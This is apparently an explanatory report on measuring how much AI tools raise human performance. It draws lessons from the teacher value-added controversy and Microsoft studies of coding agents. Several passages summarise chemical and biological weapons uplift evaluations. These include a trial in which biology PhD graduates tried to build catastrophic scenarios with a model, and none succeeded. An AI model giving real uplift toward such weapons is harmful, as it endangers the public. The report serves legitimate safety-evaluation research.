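# Measuring how much AI adds to human performance: lessons from the teacher value-added controversy

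## What uplift studies and teacher value-added try to measure

A human uplift study is an experiment, usually a randomised trial, that measures how access to an artificial intelligence (AI) system changes people's performance at a task. Researchers let one group use the system, limit another group to a specified alternative such as ordinary internet search, and compare the results. Uplift is the difference between how people perform with the system and how the same people would have performed without it.

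Education researchers in the United States have worked on a similar problem since the 1970s. They try to estimate how much a particular teacher adds to pupils' test scores when schools do not assign pupils to teachers at random. These estimates are called teacher value-added. School districts began to use them to judge teachers, and a long argument followed over whether the estimates were fair and stable. That argument produced tests and cautions that apply, with some changes, to AI.

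### Who uses the results, and why a model's score is not enough

Researchers have run uplift studies on laboratory biology, programming, legal work, customer service and other tasks. The name took hold in AI policy circles, but *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) calls it a misnomer, because some of the studies find that people do no better with AI. (An RCT is a randomised controlled trial.) People can also do worse with AI, so uplift can be negative. *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance* (Liu, Sweet and colleagues) reports a randomised trial with 2,379 undergraduates. Among sections of the same course, access to an AI tutor lowered final grades by 0.37 standard deviations (the standard deviation measures how widely scores spread).

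"Uplift" has other meanings too. Kelly, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, note that the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) associated the term with harmful tasks carried out by bad actors. OpenAI has used it for the improvement from one model version to the next, a comparison that involves no person.

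AI developers need evidence about people because they define some of their safety thresholds by what a model could help people do. Anthropic asks whether a model could significantly help someone with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and deploy chemical or biological weapons. When it assessed its Claude Mythos Preview model in April 2026, it considered uplift trials alongside automated tests and adversarial testing by experts. In one set of trials, biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model's help. None produced a plan without critical shortcomings, and Anthropic judged, partly for this reason, that the model fell short of a higher threshold.

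Governments are also interested in uplift studies. Developers that sign the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, part of a voluntary code for complying with the EU's AI Act, promise to evaluate their most advanced models, and the chapter lists human uplift studies among the suitable methods. They also promise to proceed with a model only if they have determined that its risks are acceptable. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) covered seven developers that July and found that only Anthropic had reported a human uplift trial, with groups of 8 to 10 people.

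Developers do have many benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that a model attempts on its own, so the score doesn't measure how well a person performs with the model's help. Uplift depends on what people could do without the model and on how much of its ability they can put to use. A model that gets 90% of the answers right may add nothing for an expert who would get 95% alone.

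Uplift depends on how much people draw out of the models. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, compared novices who could use several leading 2025 models with novices who had only the internet. The novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Yet the models working alone often beat the novices using them, so a forecast based on the models' scores would have overestimated the novices' scores. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, add that biology benchmarks cover factual knowledge and short tasks on a screen, not hands-on laboratory skills. Their own trial tested laboratory work and found no significant gain in the share of novices who completed it.

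Newer models have not closed the gap between test scores and practical value. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) of the research group Epoch AI tried six models on the group's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of an employee, including the two at the top of its benchmark index. Hong tested models, not people, so this is not an uplift estimate either.

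### Two outcomes, one of them unseen

Uplift compares a person with the same person in a situation that did not happen. Statisticians write this down with potential outcomes, the framework on which, as Paskov and colleagues point out, randomised trials rest. For a given person, let Y(1) be the result with the AI system and Y(0) the result without it. That person's uplift is

Y(1) − Y(0)

When a programmer does a week's work with an AI assistant, researchers can observe her outcome with the assistant, Y(1), but not what it would have been that week without it, Y(0). Asking her to repeat the week without the assistant would not recover Y(0), because she would already have seen the tasks. Researchers therefore estimate averages over groups instead, and have to decide whose results can substitute for the missing ones.

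The obvious comparison group is people who do not use AI. Suppose a firm's employees who use AI would finish 10 tasks a week without it and finish 11 with it, while the employees who do not use it finish 8.

| | Without AI, Y(0) | With AI, Y(1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Employees who use AI | 10 (unseen) | 11 (seen) |
| Employees who do not | 8 (seen) | unknown |

An analyst who compares the two groups sees 11 and 8 and reports a gap of 3. Write E[…] for an average, with the group it covers after the bar. Adding and subtracting the unseen 10 splits the gap in two:

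E[Y(1) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users] = E[Y(1) − Y(0) | users] + (E[Y(0) | users] − E[Y(0) | non-users])

11 − 8 = 1 + (10 − 8)

The 1 is the effect of AI on the people who use it. The 2 is selection, the difference these groups would have shown if nobody had installed the tool. Data on a million employees would make the estimate more precise, but it would still be 3.

Selection can also hide an effect. Suppose the employees who turn to AI are the ones falling behind, who would finish only 7 tasks without it and finish 8 with it. The gap between users and non-users is then zero, even though AI still adds one task. And even a correct estimate of 1 applies only to the employees who used AI. The others might gain more from it, or less.

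These problems arise from nonrandom assignment, because people end up with an AI tool or a teacher for reasons that also affect their results. If chance decides who gets the AI system, the average Y(0) of the two groups differs only by luck, and the selection term is zero on average. When researchers cannot randomize, they have to argue that some adjustment also removes the selection term. Much of the teacher value-added controversy is about the adjustment for earlier test scores.

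### Compared with what

Defining Y(0) as the outcome "without the AI system" leaves open what people may use instead, so the control condition has to specify it. Zhang and colleagues allowed their control group to use the internet but not AI models, and had them search through Google's "Web" tab so that AI summaries would not appear above the results.

METR, an independent group that evaluates AI systems, used a very different baseline in the pilot reported in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026). It randomly assigned participants to work with Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of working time to speed up a script that gives an AI model extra training. The Fable 5 group needed about 4.4 hours to reach the level that the Opus 4.6 group reached in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. Because everyone had AI, this figure doesn't measure how either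 group would compare with people working without it. Anthropic measures uplift on chemical and biological weapons relative to the tools available in 2023, when models were much weaker.

We can't rank uplift figures against each other when they come from comparisons with different alternatives. If someone would finish 12 tasks with a new model, 11 with last year's model and 8 with a search engine, the new model's uplift is 1 task over last year's model and 4 over the search engine. Both figures are correct. A firm deciding whether to upgrade needs the first, while a regulator asking how far AI as a whole has extended what novices can do needs the second. The regulator would miss most of the change by always comparing each model with the one before.

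The best account of how researchers handle this comes from Paskov and colleagues. In July and August 2025 they approached 53 experts, whom they found through published studies and referrals, and interviewed the 16 who agreed for 30 to 70 minutes each. Fourteen of the 16 worked at US institutions and only one at an AI company. The interviews covered 16 studies, all but one of them randomised trials with an AI group and a control group. Six dealt mainly with biology or biological risk. The smallest had fewer than 20 participants and the largest nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Researchers did not expect to publish three of the studies, for commercial or security reasons, so a review of papers alone would probably have missed them. Two members of the team separately coded each transcript for themes. They produced a list of nine difficulties that practitioners recognise, but they did not measure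 how far each one distorts results, and they had little evidence from inside AI companies.

Control conditions differed between teams. Some allowed only basic internet search or tools without AI, while others allowed human experts or alternative software. One interviewee recalled that programmers already had autocomplete before Copilot, an AI coding assistant, so the baseline for comparison already included some help.

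Researchers also have to choose whether to measure the effect of having access to AI or of using it. Kelly and colleagues define their trials as measuring the effect of AI "access or use", but researchers can only randomize who gets access, not who uses it. When Claude Opus 4 came out halfway through their data collection, Zhang and colleagues added it to the models on offer, but only 11% of participants used it. People assigned to work without AI may also use it, as 4 of the 76 people in the internet-only group of Hong and colleagues reported doing occasionally.

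Suppose half the people with access use the tool and gain 4 tasks a week, while the other half ignore it and gain nothing. Access then adds 2 tasks a week on average, and use adds 4 for those who choose it. An employer paying for everyone's licence should care about the average effect of access. Estimating the effect of use by comparing users with non-users in the group that has access reintroduces selection bias, because people in that group choose whether to use the tool.

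### Teacher value-added

Researchers can almost never assign pupils to teachers at random. Principals place pupils in classes and parents choose schools, so a class's average score reflects the pupils at least as much as the teacher. Teacher value-added is an estimate of a teacher's effect on pupils' test scores after adjusting for earlier scores and other characteristics.

Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2013), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers I*, set out how the calculation goes. The researcher predicts each pupil's score from last year's score, family background and similar facts, and subtracts the prediction from the actual score. If pupils with these histories usually score 60 and this teacher's class averages 63, the remainder is 3 points. That remainder has three parts:

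remainder = μ + θ + ε

Here μ is the teacher's value-added, θ is a shock that hits the whole class, such as a fire alarm during the test, and ε is the luck of individual pupils. Only μ is due to the teacher, and a researcher cannot separate it from θ with data from a single class. The researcher therefore uses the remainders from the teacher's other years to forecast the teacher's effect in a given year.

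Chetty and colleagues trace the approach to the economists Eric Hanushek (1971) and Richard Murnane (1975). It became policy in Tennessee, where the statistician William Sanders had run pilot studies in the 1980s. According to Kupermintz's review of the Tennessee system, a coalition of small rural districts sued the state over unequal school funding, and a broad reform followed. Businesses wanted results in return for the money. The resulting 1992 act required schools to show satisfactory yearly improvement, measured down to the classroom.

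Sanders's main argument for his system was that it was fair. He told Education Week (2000) that it was "more fair, more realistic, and more reasonable" than any other way of evaluating schools and teachers. Judging teachers by their pupils' progress is appealing because those whose pupils arrive far behind can still do well, which they never could if judged by average scores. By 2000, Florida was looking closely at the method and a district in Pueblo, Colorado, was already using it.

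Federal money spread the use of value-added further. Under Race to the Top, the Obama administration offered states grants for plans that included evaluating teachers partly on pupil achievement. Tennessee, one of two states to win in the first round, received $501 million, according to FutureEd (2018). Education Next's *The Real Story on Tennessee and the Race to the Top* reports that the state's plan based at least half of a teacher's assessment on measured achievement, including 35% on value-added where it was available. The plan also encouraged districts to use the assessments to guide salary, tenure and retention. Districts from Washington to Los Angeles calculated value-added too. Supporters expected that choosing teachers this way would raise achievement substantially. Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher one standard deviation better in value-added raises pupils' scores by about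 0.14 standard deviations in mathematics and 0.1 in English.

Critics raised two objections that matter for AI. The first is about sorting: if a principal tends to give a certain teacher pupils who were about to improve anyway, for reasons that earlier scores do not capture, the teacher still gets credit for that improvement after the adjustment. The second is about stability: an estimate can be right on average but vary too much from year to year to be a basis for deciding whether someone keeps a job.

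In this report, a baseline is a person's measured performance before the teacher or the AI system could affect it, such as last spring's test score. (Paskov and colleagues use the word for a reference point in comparing studies.) Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences rather than noise. At a reliability of 0.4, 60% of the variation among teachers' value-added estimates is noise.

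Forecast bias is how much differences in estimated value-added overstate, on average, differences in teachers' causal effects. Chetty and colleagues define it using a hypothetical experiment that assigns pupils to teachers at random. If λ is the average rise in test scores from getting a teacher whose estimated value-added is one point higher, forecast bias is B = 1 − λ. For example, if scores rise by only 0.8 points, the bias is 20%. Instead of running the experiment, they studied teachers who moved between schools and estimated that the bias was close to zero.

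A placebo test checks that a method finds no effect where none is possible. The economist Jesse Rothstein tested whether pupils' future teachers appear to affect their past scores. Brookings' *Can a teacher really impact student height?* describes another placebo test, in which researchers put pupils' heights into value-added models in place of test scores. Some commonly used single-year models showed teacher effects on height that were smaller than those on test scores but roughly similar in size. Models that used several years of classes showed none, and the researchers concluded that random error had produced the height effects. They also found no link between these effects and pupils' other measured characteristics, which is mildly reassuring about how pupils are sorted among teachers, though the researchers do not call it proof.

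### Where the comparison holds and where it breaks

The equation for the gap of 3 still holds if "this teacher's pupils" replaces "users" and "other pupils" replaces "non-users". Selection is then the difference the two groups of pupils would have shown whoever taught them. Chetty and colleagues suggest that their methods could check personnel evaluations in other professions, and Paskov and colleagues complain that uplift researchers make too little use of fields, such as economics, that have long experience of causal inference. Neither group compares teachers with AI systems. The parallel is an inference from the shared equation, and the two cases differ in several ways that the equation doesn't cover.

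Every pupil has a teacher, so there is no untreated group to show what the same pupils would have scored without one. Chetty and colleagues set the average teacher's value-added to zero. A teacher at zero may be excellent, and if every teacher in the country improved by the same amount, no one's value-added would change. An uplift trial with an internet-only control group can show whether AI helps at all, which value-added cannot do for teaching. METR's pilot compares one model with another, so it is closer to teacher value-added.

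Value-added and uplift studies also differ in how many effects they estimate and how much data they have for each. A large school system has thousands of teachers and may judge each of them on a few dozen pupils. With so many small samples, some ordinary teachers will look outstanding by luck. But having many teachers also lets researchers estimate how much teachers really differ and pull extreme estimates back towards the average. An uplift study has only one or two treatments, so it can use all its participants to estimate their effects. With a median of 110 participants, those estimates are still noisy, and there is no large population of similar treatments whose average they could be pulled towards.

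Most AI researchers can randomise, as 15 of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews did. Randomising deals with selection bias at the start of a study, although participants who break the rules or drop out can reintroduce it. Education researchers had only a few randomised experiments for checking a very large body of adjusted comparisons.

The advantage doesn't last long, because models are soon replaced. Teachers change too, and Chetty and colleagues found that a teacher's recent classes predict the next one better than older classes do. But the same teacher usually returns each year, so a district that collects three more years of data gets a better estimate of her. By the end of a three-year trial, a developer would have a good estimate of a model that few people still used. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the transcripts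 of the laboratory trial that Hong and colleagues ran in mid-2025 and found that the models had made several consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make.

A model can change while researchers are planning a trial. One person interviewed by Paskov and colleagues saw a model start refusing more requests while its name stayed the same, and could not return to the earlier version. Users change too. Another interviewee expected little uplift for a complete beginner, but perhaps a good deal for the same person after six months of practice.

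## Comparing AI users with non-users after adjusting for past performance

Many employers already have the data for a rough estimate of uplift. They know who uses an AI tool, and how much each person produced last quarter and before the tool arrived. An analyst can compare users with non-users whose earlier output was similar, and hope that this removes the selection term. Value-added researchers do the same with earlier test scores, and they have argued at length about when it works.

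### Three ways to use an earlier score

Rothstein (2010), in *Teacher Quality in Educational Production*, tested three common value-added models. Researchers can fit all three to the same test scores, but each model depends on a different assumption about how schools assign pupils to teachers.

For a pupil in fifth grade, aged 10 or 11, A4 and A5 are her scores at the end of fourth and fifth grade, and μ is her fifth-grade teacher's value-added, as before. The letter a is a constant, and e is everything else that affects the result, from help at home to luck on the day.

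In the gain-score model, the researcher subtracts the earlier score from the later one:

A5 − A4 = a + μ + e

The estimates are right on average if E[e | teacher] = 0, meaning that no teacher gets pupils who would have gained more than others anyway. A school can give one teacher all the low scorers without biasing the estimates, as long as low scorers grow at the same rate as high scorers.

In the lagged-score model, the researcher predicts the later score from the earlier one and lets the data determine how much weight, b, the earlier score gets:

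A5 = a + bA4 + μ + e

The condition is now E[e | teacher, A4] = 0. This means that among pupils with the same fourth-grade score, which teacher a pupil gets must be unrelated to anything else that affects the fifth-grade score. Chetty and colleagues use a version of this model with more controls.

The fixed-effects model has an extra term, p, for each pupil's own usual rate of growth, which the researcher estimates from several years of scores:

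A5 − A4 = a + p + μ + e

Schools may now sort pupils by p to any extent, but they must not assign teachers in response to a pupil's good and bad years. In every grade, e has to average zero whichever teachers the pupil has had or will have: E[e | p, teachers in all grades] = 0. If a principal moves a child to the most patient teacher because of one bad year, this condition fails.

The choice of model can decide which teacher looks better. Here are two invented classes.

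| | Teacher A's class | Teacher B's class |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average score, fourth grade | 40 | 60 |
| Average score, fifth grade | 48 | 65 |
| Gain | 8 | 5 |
| These pupils' usual yearly gain | 7 | 4 |

Teacher A is 3 points better on gain scores. In a lagged-score model with b = 0.8, B's pupils, who started 20 points ahead, should finish 16 points ahead (0.8 × 20). They finish 17 ahead, so B is 1 point better. The teachers tie in the fixed-effects model because each class gained 1 point more than usual. Data on more pupils would not show which answer is right, because that depends on how the school formed the classes.

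### Fifth-grade teachers and fourth-grade gains

To learn how schools form classes, Rothstein checked whether fifth-grade teachers appear to affect their pupils' fourth-grade gains. The real effect must be zero, because a fifth-grade teacher cannot change what a pupil learned in fourth grade. If an effect appears anyway, schools must be sorting pupils in some way connected with those gains.

The test of the gain-score model groups pupils by their fifth-grade teacher and compares the groups' average gains during fourth grade, before those teachers taught them. It compares pupils only within the same school, since families choose schools. Classes of about 20 will differ somewhat by luck, so the test estimates how much variation luck would produce and subtracts it. If schools assign pupils without regard to anything connected with their gains, almost no variation should remain.

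Rothstein's data covered 60,740 North Carolina pupils who were in fifth grade in 2001, in 3,040 classrooms and 868 schools. Fifth-grade teachers' apparent effects on fourth-grade gains, which they could not have caused, had a standard deviation of 0.08 in both mathematics and reading, measured in standard deviations of pupils' scores. Their estimated effects on fifth-grade gains, some of which must be real, had standard deviations of 0.15 in mathematics and 0.11 in reading. The effects on fourth-grade gains were therefore about half as large as those on fifth-grade gains in mathematics and about three-quarters as large in reading. They did not shrink when Rothstein also accounted for pupils' fourth-grade teachers. Kinsler (2012), in *Assessing Rothstein's critique of teacher value-added models*, rebuilt the dataset with 64,367 pupils and got almost the same figures.

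Fifth-grade teachers' apparent effects on fourth-grade gains matter because gains in the two years had a correlation of −0.41. Pupils who gained unusually much in fourth grade tended to gain little in fifth. This is largely mean reversion, and it makes a teacher look worse than she is if she receives pupils who have just had a good year.

The other two models need adapted versions of the test. For the lagged-score model, the researcher holds the fourth-grade score constant and asks whether the fifth-grade teacher predicts the third-grade score. The fixed-effects model allows schools to sort students by permanent growth rate, so fifth-grade teachers may appear to affect earlier gains. If that is the only kind of sorting, teachers' apparent effects on third-grade gains should be proportional to their apparent effects on fourth-grade gains. In mathematics, they departed from proportionality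 by far more than chance would explain, with a test statistic of 2,136 against a rejection threshold of 1,684.

Rothstein rejected all three models, and concluded that policies based on them "will reward or punish teachers who do not deserve it".

### Sorting without bias

Goldhaber and Chaplin (2012), in *Assessing the Rothstein Test*, replied that sorting pupils does not necessarily bias estimates of teachers' effects. In many places the spring test results don't arrive until autumn, after schools have formed the next year's classes, so a school may use third-grade scores to assign pupils to fifth-grade teachers. Fifth-grade teacher assignments will then predict third-grade scores even among pupils with equal fourth-grade scores, and the lagged-score model will fail Rothstein's test. But if what a pupil knew in third grade matters in fifth grade only through what she knew at the end of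 fourth, controlling for fourth-grade scores accounts for the sorting, and the teacher estimates are unbiased.

The same can happen when a school keeps classmates together from one year to the next. Goldhaber and Chaplin also found that the test can produce false alarms because researchers usually assume straight-line relationships between scores. The true relationships are slightly curved, and the leftover curvature can look like an effect of future teachers.

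They simulated 16,000 pupils and 800 teachers to see how much this matters. In one simulation, schools sorted pupils on third- and fourth-grade scores, and the teacher estimates had no bias. Rothstein's test still rejected the model, with a statistic of 8.34 against a threshold of 1.11. Future teachers' apparent effects on pupils' earlier scores had a standard deviation of 0.33, compared with 0.13 for the estimated effects of current teachers. So the size of these impossible effects is a poor guide to the size of the bias.

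The test can reject a model even when schools assign teachers at random. Goldhaber and Chaplin had schools group pupils partly by their previous class and then randomly assign teachers to the groups. The estimates were again unbiased, but the test again rejected the model (2.01 against 1.11). The test doesn't wrongly reject the model when schools randomly assign individual pupils.

In the simulation with the most troubling implications for AI, Goldhaber and Chaplin added a hidden factor that affected both the choice of fifth-grade teacher and the fifth-grade score but was unrelated to any earlier score. The correlation between estimated and true teacher effects fell to 0.60, from about 0.99 (after correcting for noise) in the unbiased simulations. Rothstein's test relies on past scores, so it did not detect the problem at all.

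Rothstein did not dispute the logic. Goldhaber and Chaplin quote him as writing that his test is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for bias. But he argued that because a pupil's results are related from year to year, a teacher assignment connected with past results is probably connected with future ones too.

### Too few pupils per teacher

Kinsler raised a different objection, to Rothstein's test of the fixed-effects model. The test relies on statistical theory for large samples, but the data Rothstein used for it had only about 11 pupils per teacher. Kinsler simulated schools that sorted pupils only by permanent growth rate, which makes the fixed-effects model valid, and schools that also reacted to the previous year's result, which makes it invalid. The table gives the share of simulations in which the test rejected the model.

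| Pupils per teacher | Model valid | Model not valid |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 97% | 97% |
| 20 | 49% | 47% |
| 50 | 11% | 14% |
| 100 | 5% | 5% |

The middle and right columns are nearly identical, so a rejection carried almost no information about whether the model was valid. A useful test would have low numbers in the middle column and high ones on the right. Part of the problem was that the test allows the common multiplier to take absurd values. When Kinsler fixed it at a sensible value, the test rejected every invalid model, but it still rejected some valid ones in small samples.

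Kinsler then built a replacement test that, in the same simulations, rejected valid models about 5% of the time and invalid ones every time. With the North Carolina data, it still rejected the fixed-effects model in both subjects. Kinsler suspected another of the model's assumptions, that a teacher's effect on a pupil's score is permanent. Rothstein had found that measured teacher effects fade quickly. When Kinsler let the effects disappear after a year, or let 35% of each effect persist from one year to the next, his test no longer rejected the model.

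That reversal assumes that the unpredictable part of test scores has about the same variance for everyone. When Kinsler used statistical tests that don't need this assumption, they still rejected the model. He distrusts those tests in small samples, and his simulations give him some support, but his result still depends on which imperfect test one prefers.

### What is left of Rothstein's result

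The finding against plain gain scores has held up best. Goldhaber and Chaplin's main defence is that controlling for earlier scores can account for the sorting, but the gain-score model has no such control. Kinsler found that Rothstein's test of this model can give false alarms 25% of the time under some conditions, so the exact size of the impossible effects is uncertain. However, he reproduced those effects, and nobody in this exchange argued that North Carolina's schools formed classes without regard to past results.

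For models that control for earlier scores, the test is better evidence of sorting than of bias. Even real bias may be small. In Kinsler's simulations with 20 pupils per teacher, the correlation between estimated and true effects was 0.61 when the model was valid and 0.57 when sorting made it invalid. Noise from small classes lowered the correlation far more than sorting did. Researchers needed experiments and teachers' moves between schools to measure the bias itself, and they still disagree about what those moves show once the analysis controls for earlier scores.

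### Who takes up AI tools

People who take up an AI tool differ from those who don't, and not always in the same direction. Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026. The company had just begun a wide rollout of two coding agents, Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, which take typed requests and then edit and run code largely by themselves. Most studies lack records like Microsoft's, which cover everyone who could have used the tools. Researchers who infer AI use from traces in public code can mistake users who leave no trace for non-users.

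Whether engineers tried Copilot CLI was most strongly associated with whether their colleagues used it. An engineer's odds of trying it were about three times as high when more than a quarter of the engineers under the same manager's manager had recently used it as when none had. Engineers who had created at least two pull requests a week (batches of code changes submitted for review) also had 34% higher odds than those who had created none. Those who had used the older Copilot assistant in their code editor on more than 60 days in the previous quarter had 83% higher odds than those who had not used it. Senior engineers were somewhat more likely to try the tool than mid-level ones, and juniors somewhat less.

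A raw comparison at Microsoft would therefore overstate the tool's effect by including output that busy engineers were already producing. In other settings, it could understate the effect. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence (2025)* reports that Daniotti and colleagues found higher adoption among less experienced programmers in open-source Python projects from 2019 to 2024.

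The influence of colleagues could help with this problem. If two equally productive engineers differ in AI use only because one has an enthusiastic manager, comparing them is fairly safe. But Murphy-Hill and colleagues could not separate the influence of coworkers from similarity between them. Engineers who work together also share projects and deadlines, and a manager who pushes AI may also push for more output.

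Controlling for the level of past output does not account for people whose output was already growing at different rates. *Evolving with AI (2026)*, an analysis of software developers' activity logs, found that the number of characters AI users typed rose by 587 a month, compared with 75 for non-users. Comparing growth rates, like using a gain-score model, is misleading if the groups would have grown at different rates anyway. If developers tend to try AI when they start a new project, and new projects involve more typing, some of the gap would have appeared without AI. Typed characters are also an odd measure of output for people whose assistant writes part of the code.

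### Microsoft's adopters and never-users

Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a longer record of past output to compare engineers who used either command-line agent in the week of 5 January 2026 with engineers who never used one. Everyone in both groups had merged at least two pull requests in a four-week period before the rollout.

They split the never-users at random into ten groups and calculated each group's daily output from October 2024 onwards. Using data from the 461 days before the rollout, they fitted a statistical model of how the adopters' average output moved with that of the ten groups. They then used the never-users' output after 5 January to predict what the adopters would have produced without the agents. The baseline draws on more than a year of daily data, which accounts for holidays, company-wide deadlines and any steady difference between adopters and the rest.

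Over the next 115 days, the adopters merged 24.0% more pull requests than predicted (95% interval 14.5% to 33.7%). The gain was 29.4% in February and 20.0% in March and April, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Other forms of Copilot had been available to Microsoft's engineers for years, so the estimate measures the effect of adding command-line agents to the AI tools they already had.

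The estimate also depends on a comparison group that the researchers defined partly by what engineers did after the rollout. Never-users had to have avoided the agents then as well as before. Someone who moved to a job with little coding in February would have had little reason to try one, and would have remained in the comparison group while their output fell. The predicted output for adopters would then be too low, and the estimated gain too high. It is unclear how many such people there were. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also note that they work for Microsoft, which sells AI tools and owns the maker of Copilot CLI.

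Pull request counts, like test scores, may change without a matching change in what people care about. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) combined AI usage records with data on the work of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. Their matched event study followed developers around the time they started using an AI tool and compared them with similar developers. Autonomous coding agents raised the number of commits, or saved code changes, by a cumulative 180%. The effect on software releases was much smaller, and across four app marketplaces they found moderately more new apps but no increase in total app usage. They attribute the difference to human bottlenecks in the later stages of production. An employer who measured output by commits would therefore badly overestimate how much more finished software AI had produced,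 even after adjusting perfectly for past commits.

### Comparing each engineer with themselves

A fixed-effects model removes every stable difference between people, including differences that nobody has measured. Heilman, Kyllo and Murphy-Hill (2026), in *GitHub Copilot and Developer Productivity*, applied one to 16,223 Microsoft engineers over 43 weeks of 2025, when Copilot was mainly an assistant inside the code editor. For each engineer and week, their equation was roughly

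log of expected pull requests = engineer + week + level of Copilot use + coding hours + browser hours

The "engineer" term works like p in the teacher model. It absorbs skill, seniority and anything else about a person that stays the same, while "week" absorbs whatever affects everyone at once. The remaining comparison is between weeks when an engineer used Copilot a lot and weeks when the same engineer did not use it.

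Engineers completed 21% more pull requests in weeks of low Copilot use than in weeks of no use, 39% more in weeks of moderate use and 40.5% more in weeks of high use. These differences can be read as Copilot's effect only if nothing outside the equation raises both Copilot use and output in the same week. The teacher model makes the same assumption about years, since it requires that students' assignment to teachers not respond to their good and bad years.

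Heilman and colleagues checked for that threat in several ways. Use of Microsoft's AI in Word, Excel and similar programs, which should not produce code, was almost unrelated to pull requests. An engineer's Copilot use predicted only 1% to 2% more pull requests from teammates, so a deadline shared by the whole team is an unlikely explanation. The increase was largest for pull requests that changed seven or more files, so engineers were not simply cutting the same work into smaller pieces.

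In one of the checks, engineers who used Copilot more in a given week also reviewed more of their colleagues' code. Heilman and colleagues take this as evidence that people weren't just shifting time from reviewing to writing. But an engineer having an unusually energetic week would also write and review more, with or without Copilot. Heilman and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out bursts of motivation, or weeks when the tasks were easier in ways that file counts don't show.

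The measure of Copilot use is also a problem because it counts the prompts engineers wrote, the suggestions they accepted, and the suggestions Copilot made, which appear automatically as people type. An hour of writing new code therefore produces many interactions and a good part of a pull request, while an hour of hunting for a bug may produce little of either. Both count as one hour of coding time, so some of the 40% could simply reflect the kind of work engineers were doing that week.

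Coding time is also not a baseline in this report's sense, because Copilot can affect it. If the tool cuts a job from ten hours to six and the engineer goes home early, the model compares that week with her other six-hour weeks and misses some of the benefit. Heilman and colleagues recognise this and describe their result as an effect on efficiency that may understate the total gain. The bias from saved hours is in the opposite direction to the bias from easier work, and the records do not show which is larger.

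The second Microsoft study shows how much the type of task may matter. Engineers merged 24.9% more pull requests in weeks when they used Copilot CLI than in their own weeks without an agent, and 11.4% more in weeks when they used Claude Code. This surprised Murphy-Hill and colleagues, since developers elsewhere generally preferred Claude Code for this kind of work. They suggest that engineers may have used the tools for different tasks, or that Copilot CLI may have suited Microsoft's way of working better. If differences in tasks can account for a 13.5-point gap between two AI tools, they could account for much of the gap between using a tool and not using one.

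### Does next quarter's adoption predict last quarter's output?

Rothstein's question carries over to AI with little change. An engineer who first uses a tool in July cannot have used it to do her work in April. Suppose the tool arrives at the start of the third quarter, and let D be 1 for people who take it up then and 0 for people who don't. With Y1, Y2 and Y3 for output in the three quarters, the analyst estimates uplift as c in

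Y3 = a + bY2 + cD + e

For the placebo test, she runs the same calculation one quarter earlier, leaving D as it is:

Y2 = a + bY1 + cD + e

Nobody had the tool in the second quarter, so c should now be close to zero. Here are the average pull requests per person at an invented firm where c is not close to zero.

| | Jan–Mar | Apr–Jun | Jul–Sep |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| People who take up the tool in July | 20 | 26 | 30 |
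| People who don't | 20 | 21 | 22 |

The groups started level, but by the spring the future adopters were 5 pull requests ahead. Since they had not yet adopted the tool, its placebo "effect" is 5. Suppose each extra pull request in one quarter predicts 0.6 more in the next. The adopters would then be expected to be 3 ahead in the summer (0.6 × 5), but they are 8 ahead, so the estimated uplift is 5.

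Whether that estimate is right depends on why the groups separated in the spring. The firm may have had few licences and given them to whoever had done best from April to June. In that case, controlling for spring output removes the bias, as it does when schools sort students by scores that the model includes, and the true uplift is 5. Or the adopters may have moved in April to a fast-growing project that would have brought them to 30 anyway, in which case the true uplift is zero. The placebo test fails identically in both cases, so the analyst needs to find out how people got the tool. Asking whoever handed out the licences may help more than running another regression.

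Goldhaber and Chaplin also suggest checking teacher value-added estimates by adding the older result as another control and seeing whether the estimate changes. The same check works here. If the estimate changes a lot when Y1 is added alongside Y2, controlling for a single quarter was not enough.

The test should be somewhat more dependable for AI than for teachers. Goldhaber and Chaplin note that their technical false alarms arise partly because every pupil had another teacher the year before, whose effects are still in the scores. They expect less trouble with one-off treatments such as job training. A person's first AI tool is a one-off treatment, but her second is not, because the first may still be affecting her performance. Microsoft's users of the older Copilot were more likely to try the command-line version, so future adopters of the new tool may have been ahead already because the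 old one had helped them. An analyst can reduce this problem by comparing people with the same history of AI use. The problem Kinsler identified with small classes also mostly disappears when one tool has thousands of users, although it would return if an analyst estimated a separate effect for every team.

People often know that an AI tool is coming and may put off tedious jobs until it arrives, a complication that schools rarely have. Their output then dips before adoption and jumps afterwards, so the tool affects their performance before they start using it. Leaving out data from the last few weeks before adoption would help.

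Both Microsoft studies include a version of the placebo test. Murphy-Hill and colleagues pretended that the rollout had happened on 6 October 2025, three months early, and estimated an effect of −1.1% (95% interval −10.6% to +8.6%). There was therefore no clear sign that the people who would adopt in January were already improving faster in the autumn. The interval does not rule out a lead of 8%, but even a lead that large would leave most of the 24% unexplained. Heilman and colleagues added the following week's Copilot use to their equation and found that it was slightly negatively related to the current week's output. This makes it less likely that productive spells lasting several weeks are the main explanation.

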